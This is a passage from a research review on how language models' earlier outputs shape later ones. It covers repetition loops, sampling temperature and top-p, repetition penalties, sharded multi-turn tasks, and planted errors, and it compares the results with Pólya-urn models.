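Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the effect of repeating a behaviour without repeating the words. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 earlier exchanges in which a user asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The planted replies were those of a particular character, such as a narcissist. The character would say yes to half the statements and no to the rest, so the model couldn't do well just by copying the most common answer. They then measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit the character.

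They treat each example as evidence about which character the model should play. Their formula is

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m,

where N is the number of examples. The constant b is the log-odds before any examples, γ sets how strongly the examples count, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, makes each further example add less than the one before. The last term covers steering, an intervention that adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push it towards the character. The strength of the push is m, and a is its effect per unit. Without steering, the term is zero.

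Plotted against N^(1−α), the probability follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau. The two characters are equally likely when the log-odds reach zero, which without steering happens at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

On data held out from the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98. The tests also included two other models of similar size, from the Qwen and Gemma families.

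Invented figures help show how this differs from a linear urn function. With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover is at 16 examples. A Pólya urn that starts with about 0.3 balls for the character and 16.3 against it has the same starting probability and crossover.

| Examples that fit the character | Bigelow and colleagues' formula | Pólya urn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 12% | 21% |
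| 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 36 | 88% | 69% |
| 64 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 86% |

The urn moves sooner but approaches certainty much more slowly. In an endless run, the urn would be sure to give a contrary answer again, whereas under the formula the chance of one shrinks so fast that a model conditioned on its own answers could go on forever without giving another. That prediction is an extrapolation, because Bigelow and colleagues tested no more than 128 examples. They also supplied every example, so they measured how the model responds to a given history, not what happens when it extends that history itself.

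More importantly for conversations, an urn function depends only on shares, whereas Bigelow and colleagues' formula uses the number of examples, N. Their histories contained only answers that fit the character, but their assumptions also imply that in a mixed history the log-odds depend on the lead of one kind of answer over the other, divided by N^α. With the same γ and α as above and no initial preference, the leading kind has a 65% chance of coming next after a history of six answers to four, and an 88% chance after 60 to 40. In a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour, the figures are 58% and 60%. An experimenter could plant both histories and see which prediction is closer. If the formula's is, then the next reply doesn't depend only on the share, and a long conversation would be harder to turn around than a short one with the same mixture.

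### Temperature and the exit from a loop

The feedback also depends on the temperature at which the program draws tokens. Suppose a network has learned the Pólya rule exactly and, given two reds and one black, assigns red a probability of 2/3. A temperature of T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities, so the odds of two to one become four to one and red's chance rises to 4/5. With this squared feedback, a model that has learned a linear rule can behave like an urn that ends in monopoly.

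Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, derives a similar result for loops. Let Δ be the gap in score between the token that continues the loop and its closest rival. At a low temperature T, the chance of leaving the loop at that token is roughly e^(−Δ/T). If the gap grows as γ ln c, where c is the number of copies so far and γ is a constant, this chance shrinks in proportion to c^(−γ/T). If T is below γ, these chances have a finite sum, so the model may never leave the loop. When T is at least γ, the model is certain to leave eventually.

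In the loops that Farid measured in GPT-2 and Pythia, which are both old, small models, the gap grew at first and then levelled off. The model is then certain to escape eventually at any temperature above zero, but it can take a very long time. With a gap of 6 at one token in the loop and much larger gaps elsewhere, a model would escape about once in 400 copies at a temperature of 1 and once in 160,000 at 0.5. Farid also tried raising the temperature whenever a loop began. This got rid of exact loops, but the text was no more coherent than with the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the copies already in the context, which trap the model and remain there at any temperature.

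Many programs also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 90%, and never draws the rest. Once the token that continues a loop has a probability of at least 90%, it is the only token left. Chen and Wang (2026) tested this in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* on eleven open models with up to 9 billion weights. They repeated sentences and other short texts up to 200 times and computed the exact probability of each next token. With top-p at 90%, between 71% and 100% of the texts, depending on the model, eventually became loops that the model could not leave at any token. Without top-p, every loop kept some chance of ending. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 before applying top-p reduces the probability needed to exclude all other tokens from 90% to about 82%.

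Top-p sampling thus removes the small chance of escape on which the Ergodic Theorem depends, so a loop can be a lock-in in the strictest sense. In output of ordinary length, cutting tokens makes less difference than this suggests. Chen and Wang had two models write 360 structured texts each, such as tables, lists and data files, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 with no tokens cut, 53 texts by Qwen3-4B and 40 by Llama-3.1-8B looped until the limit. With the developers' recommended settings, which do cut tokens, 59 and 54 did. At a temperature of 1 with no tokens cut, only 24 and 0 did.

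### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Its effect on a loop depends on whether it grows with each repetition. A presence penalty subtracts the same amount however often a token has occurred. Subtracting 1 raises the probability at which top-p leaves no exit from the loop to 96%, up from 90%, but a strong loop soon passes that too. In ten of Chen and Wang's eleven models, at least 77% of the texts still had no exit with this penalty. A frequency penalty subtracts more for every occurrence. When it counted occurrences over the whole context, no text in any model stayed locked through the last ten copies. The growing penalty eventually outweighs the increasing returns, as rising prices do in Arthur's model.

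A frequency penalty can fail to break a loop if it counts only recent tokens. When it covers only the last 64 tokens, it stops growing once the loop fills that window. With this limit, most texts stayed locked in loops in every model but one.

Penalties also have drawbacks, because much repetition is useful. A popular penalty called DRY, which grows with the length of the repeated passage, cut the models' accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on maths problems, where derivations have to reuse the same expressions. When users explicitly asked for repeated text, DRY reduced the success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

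### Are positions like words?

In the monthly spreadsheet example, the language model writes something different at each turn but keeps assuming that the user thinks in months, so this is not a repetition loop. Extending the urn model from loops to conversations requires assuming that a position is reinforced in much the same way as a sentence.

Bigelow and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for this. Their model kept to a character even though the answers varied between yes and no, so the examples must have reinforced something more general than a word. *From Drift to Coherence* also provides some evidence. When models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, their beliefs drifted in the early stages. Earlier answers therefore seem to affect later ones, but the drift violates the martingale property, which the share of one colour in a Pólya urn would satisfy.

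Wang's results are weak evidence against the idea that models reinforce a position by restating it. When a block of words related to the noun replaced the copies, the models gave more probability to the noun's synonyms, but the noun stayed at 1% to 3%. Exact copies had a much larger effect on the noun's probability. If most of the reinforcement in a loop comes from copying exact words, a model that restates its assumption differently each time will show much less reinforcement. The evidence is weak because a related word is not a restatement of a claim, and the rise in the synonyms could even be a sign that something broader than the word was being reinforced.

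A repetition penalty acts on a model's wording and doesn't detect whether the underlying assumption has changed. It can stop a model from writing "monthly total" for the tenth time, but the model can switch to "total per calendar month" and keep the same table.

It seems reasonable to infer the direction of the effect from loops, since repeating a behaviour also makes it more likely to recur. The size of the effect and the shape of the curve have to come from experiments on positions. One could plant the monthly assumption in two, four or eight earlier replies, with identical wording in one set of histories and different wording each time in another. A third set would contain replies of the same length on a neutral subject. If the varied wording makes the next table monthly about as often as the identical wording does, the position itself is being reinforced. If it has no more effect than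 the neutral replies, the model was only copying words. The model should then continue for several turns from its own replies, because a strong response to a planted history doesn't show that the model would have produced that history itself.

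## Early assumptions when a task arrives in pieces

A model that guesses a missing detail and then builds on the guess is repeating an assumption, even if it never repeats a sentence. Sharded conversations give it many chances to do this, because the user holds back most of the task at first. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) introduced this design in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split problems from existing tests into pieces so they could compare a model's score in a conversation with its score when it got the whole problem at once.

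### The sharded test

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the user asks how long he needs to collect 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The full version gives the whole problem in one message. The concatenated version also uses one message but lists the facts as bullet points. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then mentions his sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting in separate messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours and then have to discard that answer.

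Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation so far and rewording it. The conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or the pieces run out, so a model that answers at every turn gets several attempts. Nobody tells the tested model that more details are coming. Laban and colleagues checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that faults in the simulation had affected the result in about 2% of them.

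The main experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions from six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising sets of documents. Ten runs of each version made more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower in sharded conversations than with the full instruction. Scores with the concatenated version were 95.1% of those with the full instruction, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

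### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts, using the ten scores, from 0 to 100, that each model had for each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of those scores, roughly how well the model does in a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell 16% and unreliability rose 112% from the full to the sharded version.

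Suppose one model always solves the same six of ten problems and never the other four, while a second solves each of the ten in six runs out of ten. Both average 60, but the first has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0, while the second has 100 for both. Sharding moved models towards the second pattern.

On tasks graded pass or fail, this split can make the loss of ability look smaller than it is. Any problem that a model solves in two to eight of its ten runs gets an aptitude of 100, so a model could drop from ten successes to five without losing any aptitude. The unreliability figure is still useful for a theory of path dependence because it shows that a model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in another. Lock-in would produce this variation, but so would chance in the final reply that is independent of earlier turns.

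In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o ran at a temperature of zero, where the program always picks the most likely token. Its unreliability was only 2.8 on full instructions but 29.7 in sharded conversations, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Chat systems are not perfectly repeatable at this setting, and Laban and colleagues suggest that a difference of one token in an early turn leads to larger differences later. A path-dependent process would behave this way, although the simulated user can also reveal the pieces in a different order once the replies differ.

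### Early answers and restated tasks

In code and maths conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model's first answer came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Every model did better when it answered late. But this is only a correlation, and problems that lead a model to guess early may also be harder.

Models' answers grew longer with each attempt in three of the four tasks that Laban and colleagues measured. Even when programs were correct, those written from instructions given in pieces were 27% longer than those written from the full instruction, which suggests that models add to an old answer when they should start again. But in a translation task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini performed no worse when the instruction arrived in pieces. Each new piece only added sentences to translate, so no earlier work had to change.

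Two other results fit the urn model less well. Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into varying numbers of pieces, from one to eight. Unreliability rose sharply with two pieces and changed little with more. If each reply that built on a wrong guess strengthened that guess, eight pieces should cause clearly more unreliability than two. Models also underused some of what the user had supplied. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from the latest message, but only about 8% each to documents from the second and third messages. An answer can therefore omit a detail even if no earlier reply displaced it.

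Restating the whole task at the end recovers part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 in sharded conversations and 76.6 when the user finished by listing every piece again. It averaged 90.9 when given the same list in a new conversation. The last message was equally complete in both cases, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it and then paste the result into a new chat, which makes many of these failures easy to fix.

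### Newer models and changing requests

The models in that experiment, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests newer ones with users who also change their minds. Each conversation is built backwards from an ordinary test problem and ends with exactly that problem, so the original answer key still applies. Along the way the user may reveal a detail, revise one (a restaurant in New York becomes one in Brooklyn), or switch to a related task (from finding a restaurant to booking it).

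GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of 200 school maths problems when each was given in a single message, and 80.5% after two changes of each kind. With only one kind of change, it solved 87.5% after two switches, 96.0% after two reveals and 97.0% after two revisions. Revisions come closest to testing entrenchment, because the user replaces a value the model has already worked with. In maths, at least, GPT 5.5 seldom kept using the old number after the user explicitly corrected it. Revealing details did more harm in a search task, where its score fell from 65% to 46%.

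Some failures after a switch happened because the model lost track of the request. When Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.1 state what the user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches. Supplying the correct request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries with switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when the request came in a single message.

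The original kind of sharding still lowers accuracy sharply. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. Several newer models did well on code, where GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%. In maths, however, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 95% to 65%, a far larger drop than GPT 5.5's when details arrived late.

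Both maths tests used problems from the same collection, so the difference needs explaining. Tack and colleagues revealed details in only two later messages, and they opened them with phrases like "Wait, I forgot to mention", which make clear that the new detail belongs to the old question. The use of different models may also account for some of the difference. But if the opening phrases matter, much of the loss in sharded conversations comes from uncertainty about how to interpret the next message.

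### Removing the model's replies

Deleting a model's earlier replies tests more directly whether those replies cause the loss. Huang and colleagues did this with sharded maths problems and recovered part of the loss. In some of the conversations this fixed, the model had invented a detail early on and kept using it for several turns. In another, it had concluded from a faulty argument that the problem was impossible. In real chats, though, deleting all the replies made answers slightly worse on average. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often improved them, which suggests that models need some record of what they did but not the full text.

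The video experiments in *The Cost of Conversation* present the clues word for word in a fixed order, which avoids a weakness of the original design, where a simulated user could react to the model's replies. Across 18 models and 10,023 questions, models kept 97.0% of their full-paragraph accuracy when the clues were listed in one message and 75.2% when they came one per turn.

The researchers also greyed out some video frames to see how much the answers depended on them. When the clues came in one paragraph, greying the frames that contained the evidence lowered accuracy by 15.0 points more than greying the same number of other frames. In conversations the difference was only 5.7 points, but deleting the earlier replies brought it back up to 13.7. When a model can see its earlier replies, it seems to rely more on them and less on the video.

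Editing the conversation history removes one pattern but may add another. Changing every earlier reply to "Noted." helped four of six models, but one small model, Kimi-VL-A3B, fell from 20.8% to 7.9% because it copied "Noted." as its final answer to about two thirds of the questions.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between full and sharded versions in five models on a scale from 0 to 1. It ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B and averaged 0.186. Replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" recovered only 0.027, about a seventh of the average gap. This edit fixed a much larger share of the failures than the share of successes it broke, but successes were more than twice as common. On 264 conversations, a single "Acknowledged" gained 0.069 and repeating the word to the length of the original reply gained 0.068, so length was not the reason for the gain.

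The average effect was small, but it varied widely between tasks. Editing raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software tools and lowered them by 0.133 in coding, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful code. The gain on tool calls may have little to do with entrenchment. In one such task, the user wants the total area of three triangular gardens, which takes three calls. A model that has already written two of the calls may not repeat them when the third garden comes up, but the grader scores only the final reply, which must contain all three. Replacing the earlier calls with "Acknowledged" could prompt the model to write the full set.

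### Editing one reply at a time

An average over whole histories can't show which replies matter. Li and colleagues therefore replaced one reply at a time with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model rewrite every later reply. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when given the full instruction, and made 1,440 edits.

In 151 of the conversations (63.7%), at least one edit improved the final score, and in 100 of those 151, several different edits did. So the outcome often did not depend on a single wrong turn. Averaged over conversations, 31.5% of edits raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it.

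These figures make the method look more effective than it is. All the conversations had gone badly, and on a pass-or-fail task a score of zero can only stay the same or rise. Each conversation also got about six edits. If rerunning a failed conversation without an edit succeeded 15% of the time, at least one of six independent reruns would succeed 62% of the time, almost exactly the share that Li and colleagues found.

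To control for this, the researchers took 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations and, for each edit, also had the model rewrite everything after the original reply. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of 219 edits, 57 beat the unedited rerun, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. Individual replies therefore have an effect beyond luck, at least in this model, but the 63.7% figure shouldn't be read as the share of failures that one bad reply caused. When the researchers repeated 60 of the largest effects twice more, only 43 came out the same way each time.

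The model rewrites everything after the edit, so this experiment comes close to testing the urn model's prediction that early changes matter most. Li and colleagues found that earlier edits helped slightly more, with a correlation of only −0.139 between a reply's position and the effect of editing it. They describe this correlation as weak, and at first sight it counts against the urn model.

In fact, the urn would also predict a weak correlation. Suppose a conversation has six earlier replies and the chance that editing reply *k* rescues it falls in proportion to 1/(*k* + 2), as the effect of a draw does in the urn, with an average of 14.8%, equal to the average gain in the experiment. The chance is then 24% for the first reply and 9% for the sixth. That is a large difference, but most edits fail wherever they are, so the correlation between position and success is only −0.14. (The comparison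 is rough, because the formula is for swapping a ball for one of the other colour, and "Acknowledged" only takes one away.)

A second measure fits the urn model less well. The correlation between an edit's effect and its distance from the user's final message was −0.005. If all conversations were equally long, the model would predict +0.14, because the earliest replies are the farthest from the end. Differences in length would weaken the predicted correlation, perhaps a great deal, so the results so far are consistent with either a moderate advantage for early edits or none. Comparing the first and last replies within conversations of the same length would be a better test.

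Keeping the user's messages unchanged also limits what these edits can show. The simulated user wrote them in response to the original replies, so some may make little sense after a reply is edited. The experiment also leaves out any benefit from how real users would react to a better early reply.

### Misread requests

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a misunderstanding between user and model. Training rewards helpful answers, so it is reasonable for a model to guess when details are missing. If the user then adds a detail without objecting to the guess, the model may take this as approval. That would often be right with a real user, but the simulated user in this test only releases the next piece of the task. A model could therefore do badly on the test because it has learned how people usually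 behave.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, and gave the tested model only that request. This raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with just over 90% on the full instruction. Forgetting seems to be a minor problem, because a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while rewriting raised it to 73.9%.

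But the rewriting also removes the model's earlier replies from its input. One of the system's self-generated rules tells the rewriter to use only details from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The improvement is therefore what we would expect if those replies had caused the loss. Missing information cannot explain the loss, because the user has supplied every piece by the last turn, and models do well when they get the same pieces in a list.

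Separating the two explanations requires clarifying the request without removing the replies, and vice versa. *The Cost of Conversation* contains results for all four combinations on the same 3,218 questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clues spread over turns, replies kept | Clues spread over turns, replies deleted | Everything restated at the end, replies kept | One full message |
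|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 48.9 | 57.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 46.8 | 50.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 25.8 | 31.3 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the earlier replies account for most of the loss. Deleting them gains about 6 points whether or not the user restates the question, while restating it gains less than 2. For InternVL3.5-8B, either remedy alone recovers at least two thirds of the loss. Their effects overlap, since deleting the replies gains 10.0 points when the clues are scattered but only 3.4 when the user has restated them. A clear final request apparently makes the old replies less harmful. For LLaVA-Video-7B, neither remedy helps much without the other. These are small models answering questions about videos, so the proportions may not carry over to text or to larger models. Still, the differences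 between the three make it unlikely that one explanation covers every model.

One result from Chen and colleagues favours misreading as a cause of failure in database tasks. Five of their eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, solved 45 or 46 of the 107 sharded tasks, although each solved at least 92% of them when given in a single message. If each model had been locked in by its own early guesses, the totals should vary more, because models differ in what they guess and how firmly they keep to it. A shared cause, such as pieces that most models misread, seems likelier. It would help to know whether the five models failed on the same tasks.

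Chen and colleagues also had users propose a change and then withdraw it. In one problem about the cost of 4 bags, the user asks about buying 2 and then decides to keep 4. Accuracy in these conversations was 8.1 points lower than in ordinary sharded ones, and in 60% of the new errors the final response included the rejected proposal. These errors resemble entrenchment, although the user made the proposal. When the same proposal and rejection followed the full task in a single message, before the model had written anything, accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. Mentioning the rejected option therefore seems enough to cause most of the drop. The model's replies may add to it, since the drop in conversations is larger relative to their lower starting score.

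## Wrong answers that stay in the conversation

The wrong figure in the budget example, $2,400 a month instead of $2,600, could affect later replies in several ways. The model may repeat it when the user asks again, or having the mistake in its history may make the model more likely to make others. A later calculation may be correct except that it starts from $2,400. This last error can occur without reinforcement, so an experiment has to distinguish it from a change in how the model answers.

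Early evidence came from single replies. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one step, such as whether 9,677 is prime. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave the false factorisation 13 × 745. When asked about such false claims in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers called this snowballing, because one early mistake led to others that the model would not otherwise make.

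Within each set of 500 questions, the correct answer was always the same, and GPT-4 got only 16.6% right, far worse than guessing. Its first word probably came from a fixed tendency, and the false justification followed, so the result doesn't show that the first word could easily have gone the other way. Both models are long out of date, and even at the time, most of the wrong answers disappeared when the prompt told the models to think step by step.

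### A running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes in one turn cause new mistakes in later ones. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, they gave the model one word from the list, and it had to add that word's value to a running total. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

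A small constant risk of error at each turn would produce some of this decline. A model that is right 99% of the time at each turn gets through 100 turns without a mistake in 37% of runs. But accuracy at individual turns also fell, even though the scoring didn't count inherited errors. If the model's last total was 45, correct or not, and the next word was worth 10, then 55 counted as correct.

To find out why accuracy fell over long conversations, Sinha and colleagues wrote the earlier replies themselves, making a chosen share of the totals wrong. They always measured accuracy at turn 100, so the length of the conversation stayed the same. With no planted errors, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost perfect, while smaller ones did worse than at the start because of length alone. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. The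 researchers called this effect self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning is a form of carryover, a rise in the chance of a behaviour at one turn because it occurred at an earlier turn. Here the behaviour is making mistakes in general, since the correct total changes every turn, leaving no single wrong answer to copy. A model trained to continue text may predict another bad sum after a transcript full of them. Part of the fall in accuracy could also come from the scoring, which, taken literally, marks a model wrong for going back and correcting the total. But these models answered at once, without written working, so they probably didn't re-add dozens of numbers to correct it.

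Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate after a history of only wrong totals as after one with no errors. Their working did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting an ordinary model to work step by step did not remove the effect, and telling models to check their previous total gave mixed results. Keeping only the most recent turns in the history helped more, though this suits a task in which the model needs only the latest total.

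A wrong value can also persist without any reinforcement. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number a long series of records. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history, about 100 steps in, by ten. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

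In an urn that already held about a hundred correct numbers, a single wrong one would hardly have changed the odds of the next draw. The model instead seems to have added one to the latest number, so a single recent error outweighed all the correct numbers before it. This is an extreme case of short memory, and it made the error last as long as lock-in would.

Errors of this kind may be common in long tasks. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) classifies the mistakes that models make in long data-analysis sessions. Errors specific to long sessions accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. In the largest group of these errors, the current step was correct but started from an earlier wrong result.

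### Rejected drafts

Sinha and colleagues' task gave models no reason to re-examine an old answer, but *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) required 11 reasoning models to do so. Each model received problems with one or two incorrect draft solutions. It had to check each draft, state whether the draft was correct, and then write its own solution. The drafts came from strong open models, on problems that those models solved only sometimes.

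A wrong draft typically lowered the open models' scores on maths problems by 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. Stronger models lost less. On the 2025 competition, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%. These smaller drops are weak evidence because the maths sets contained only 10 to 21 problems each.

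The drafts influenced how models solved a problem as well as which answer they gave. In the Game of 24, a player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24, and each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without a draft.

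Some of the loss comes from models accepting a bad draft, but recognising the error doesn't reliably remove the draft's influence. Accuracy still fell substantially on most tests when the researchers told the models in the prompt that the draft was wrong. In attempts where the model itself had labelled the draft incorrect, NVIDIA's Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B, however, scored only 33.9% in such attempts on problems from the 2025 HMMT, another competition, compared with 58.6% when it saw no draft. The 33.9% excludes attempts in which the model accepted the draft, and that exclusion should have raised the score, so accepting bad drafts probably doesn't explain the gap.

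GPT-OSS-20B wrote none of these drafts, so a motive to defend its own work can't explain the loss. Authorship may still affect whether a model points out an error. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of a wrong claim identical and changed only its label. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from an outside source, such as a user, than when it appeared as their own thought.

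Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own latest answer repeatedly. Its accuracy declined over the rounds, while a majority vote among independent attempts grew more accurate as the number of attempts increased. This is real feedback, but a decline need not mean lock-in, because the model saw only its last answer. Suppose a correct draft leads to a correct answer 80% of the time (an invented figure) and a wrong one does so 17.5% of the time. Accuracy then approaches

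0.175 / (0.20 + 0.175) ≈ 47%,

whatever it was at first. Individual runs might keep a wrong answer for several rounds, but they would all have the same long-run odds.

The reasoning models in this study were vulnerable to earlier errors, unlike those in the running-total task, possibly because this study's prompt made them inspect the errors. Without the instruction to check the draft, GPT-OSS-20B's score on the 2025 HMMT problems rose from 20.5% to 42.3%, but Nemotron-32B's score on science questions fell from 49.4% to 39.4%, so inspection can't be the whole explanation.

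### Planted answers and stances

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put errors into the conversation. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer when asking the question. In the other, the history shows the user asking the question and the model answering it wrongly, up to ten times, before the user asks once more. Nobody points out the mistake, but a user who keeps asking the same question is probably not satisfied, so the history gives no good reason to trust the earlier answer.

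The table shows results for three commercial models. Accuracy is measured on 43 problems about shapes. Reversals are the percentage of answers that took the side opposite the model's usual one on 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor employees.

| Model and measure | Nothing planted | Two planted replies | User's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, accuracy | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
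| Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4.1, reversals | 1.8 | 20.9 | 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reversals | 4.1 | 39.5 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reversals | 3.8 | 22.9 | 9.0 |

The models lost an average of 37% of their original accuracy (about 20 percentage points) after planted replies and 39% (about 22 points) after a user's wrong suggestion. On coding problems that each model had already failed once, the average losses were 36% after five planted replies and 45% after a user's suggestion.

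The models reversed their stance in 28% of answers after planted replies and in 18% after a user's claim. Nam and colleagues conclude that models can defer more to their supposed earlier replies than to the user. But they compared two planted replies with one user claim, so repetition could explain the difference. The models kept their usual side in about 72% of answers despite the planted replies, which suggests that their fixed preferences were usually stronger than the replies' influence.

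Repeating a mistake lowered accuracy further, but by less each time. Across six multiple-choice tests, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 58.0% with no planted mistake, 48.1% after one and 37.8% after five. The first mistake lowered the average by about 10 points, and the next four together lowered it by about another 10. Similarly, when balls of one color are added to an urn, each one raises that color's share by less than the one before.

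The models' answers also became less varied. Nam and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits if all attempts at a four-choice question give the same answer and 2 bits if the four choices are equally common. Gemma2-2B's entropy averaged 0.892 bits with no planted mistakes, 0.141 after five and 0.003 after ten. Llama-3.1-8B's fell less, from 1.159 to 0.479 after ten. Planting correct answers also reduced entropy, so models seem to converge on whatever answer the history contains.

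The same thing happened with questions that have no single right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 49.4 different replies in 50 attempts at a question from one collection, but only 7.9 when the conversation history contained one of its replies five times. GPT-4.1's average fell only from 48.5 to 45.6.

### An urn fitted to copied mistakes

These experiments allow a rough test of the urn model. Nam and colleagues counted how often a model's wrong choice was the planted one on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. If the history had no effect, about a third of the wrong choices would match the planted error, because they picked it at random from the three wrong options.

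Give each wrong option *s* starting balls, and let each planted copy add one. After *n* copies, the planted option's share of the wrong answers should be

(s + n) / (3s + n).

The balls for the correct answer cancel out. For Gemma2-2B, the share after two copies was 45.4%, which gives *s* ≈ 3.0. The urn then predicts 57% after five copies and 68% after ten. The table gives the results of the same method for all seven models, with shares in percent.

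| Model | Observed after 2 copies | Predicted after 5 | Observed after 5 | Predicted after 10 | Observed after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 45 | 57 | 94 | 68 | 98 |
| Gemma2-9B | 70 | 84 | 90 | 91 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 81 | 83 | 89 | 90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66 | 81 | 80 | 89 | 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87 | 94 | 90 | 97 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 79 | 72 | 88 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58 | 73 | 65 | 83 | 75 |

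The linear urn's predictions are within two points for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both Gemma models respond more steeply than it predicts, and the other three respond more weakly. Squared feedback doesn't fix the prediction for Gemma2-2B, since fitting it to the same first figure gives only 60% and 75%. No single urn function describes all seven models, so lock-in in one would be weak evidence of lock-in in another.

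This is only an illustration, because the researchers planted the errors. The figures also cover only wrong answers, and the set of questions that a model gets wrong changes as copies of the planted error accumulate. An easy question may enter the set only when the model starts copying the error, which makes the curve steeper. Averaging questions on which the model copies readily with those on which it hardly copies makes the curve flatter. A better test would measure the probability of all four choices on each question separately.

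### Training on planted mistakes

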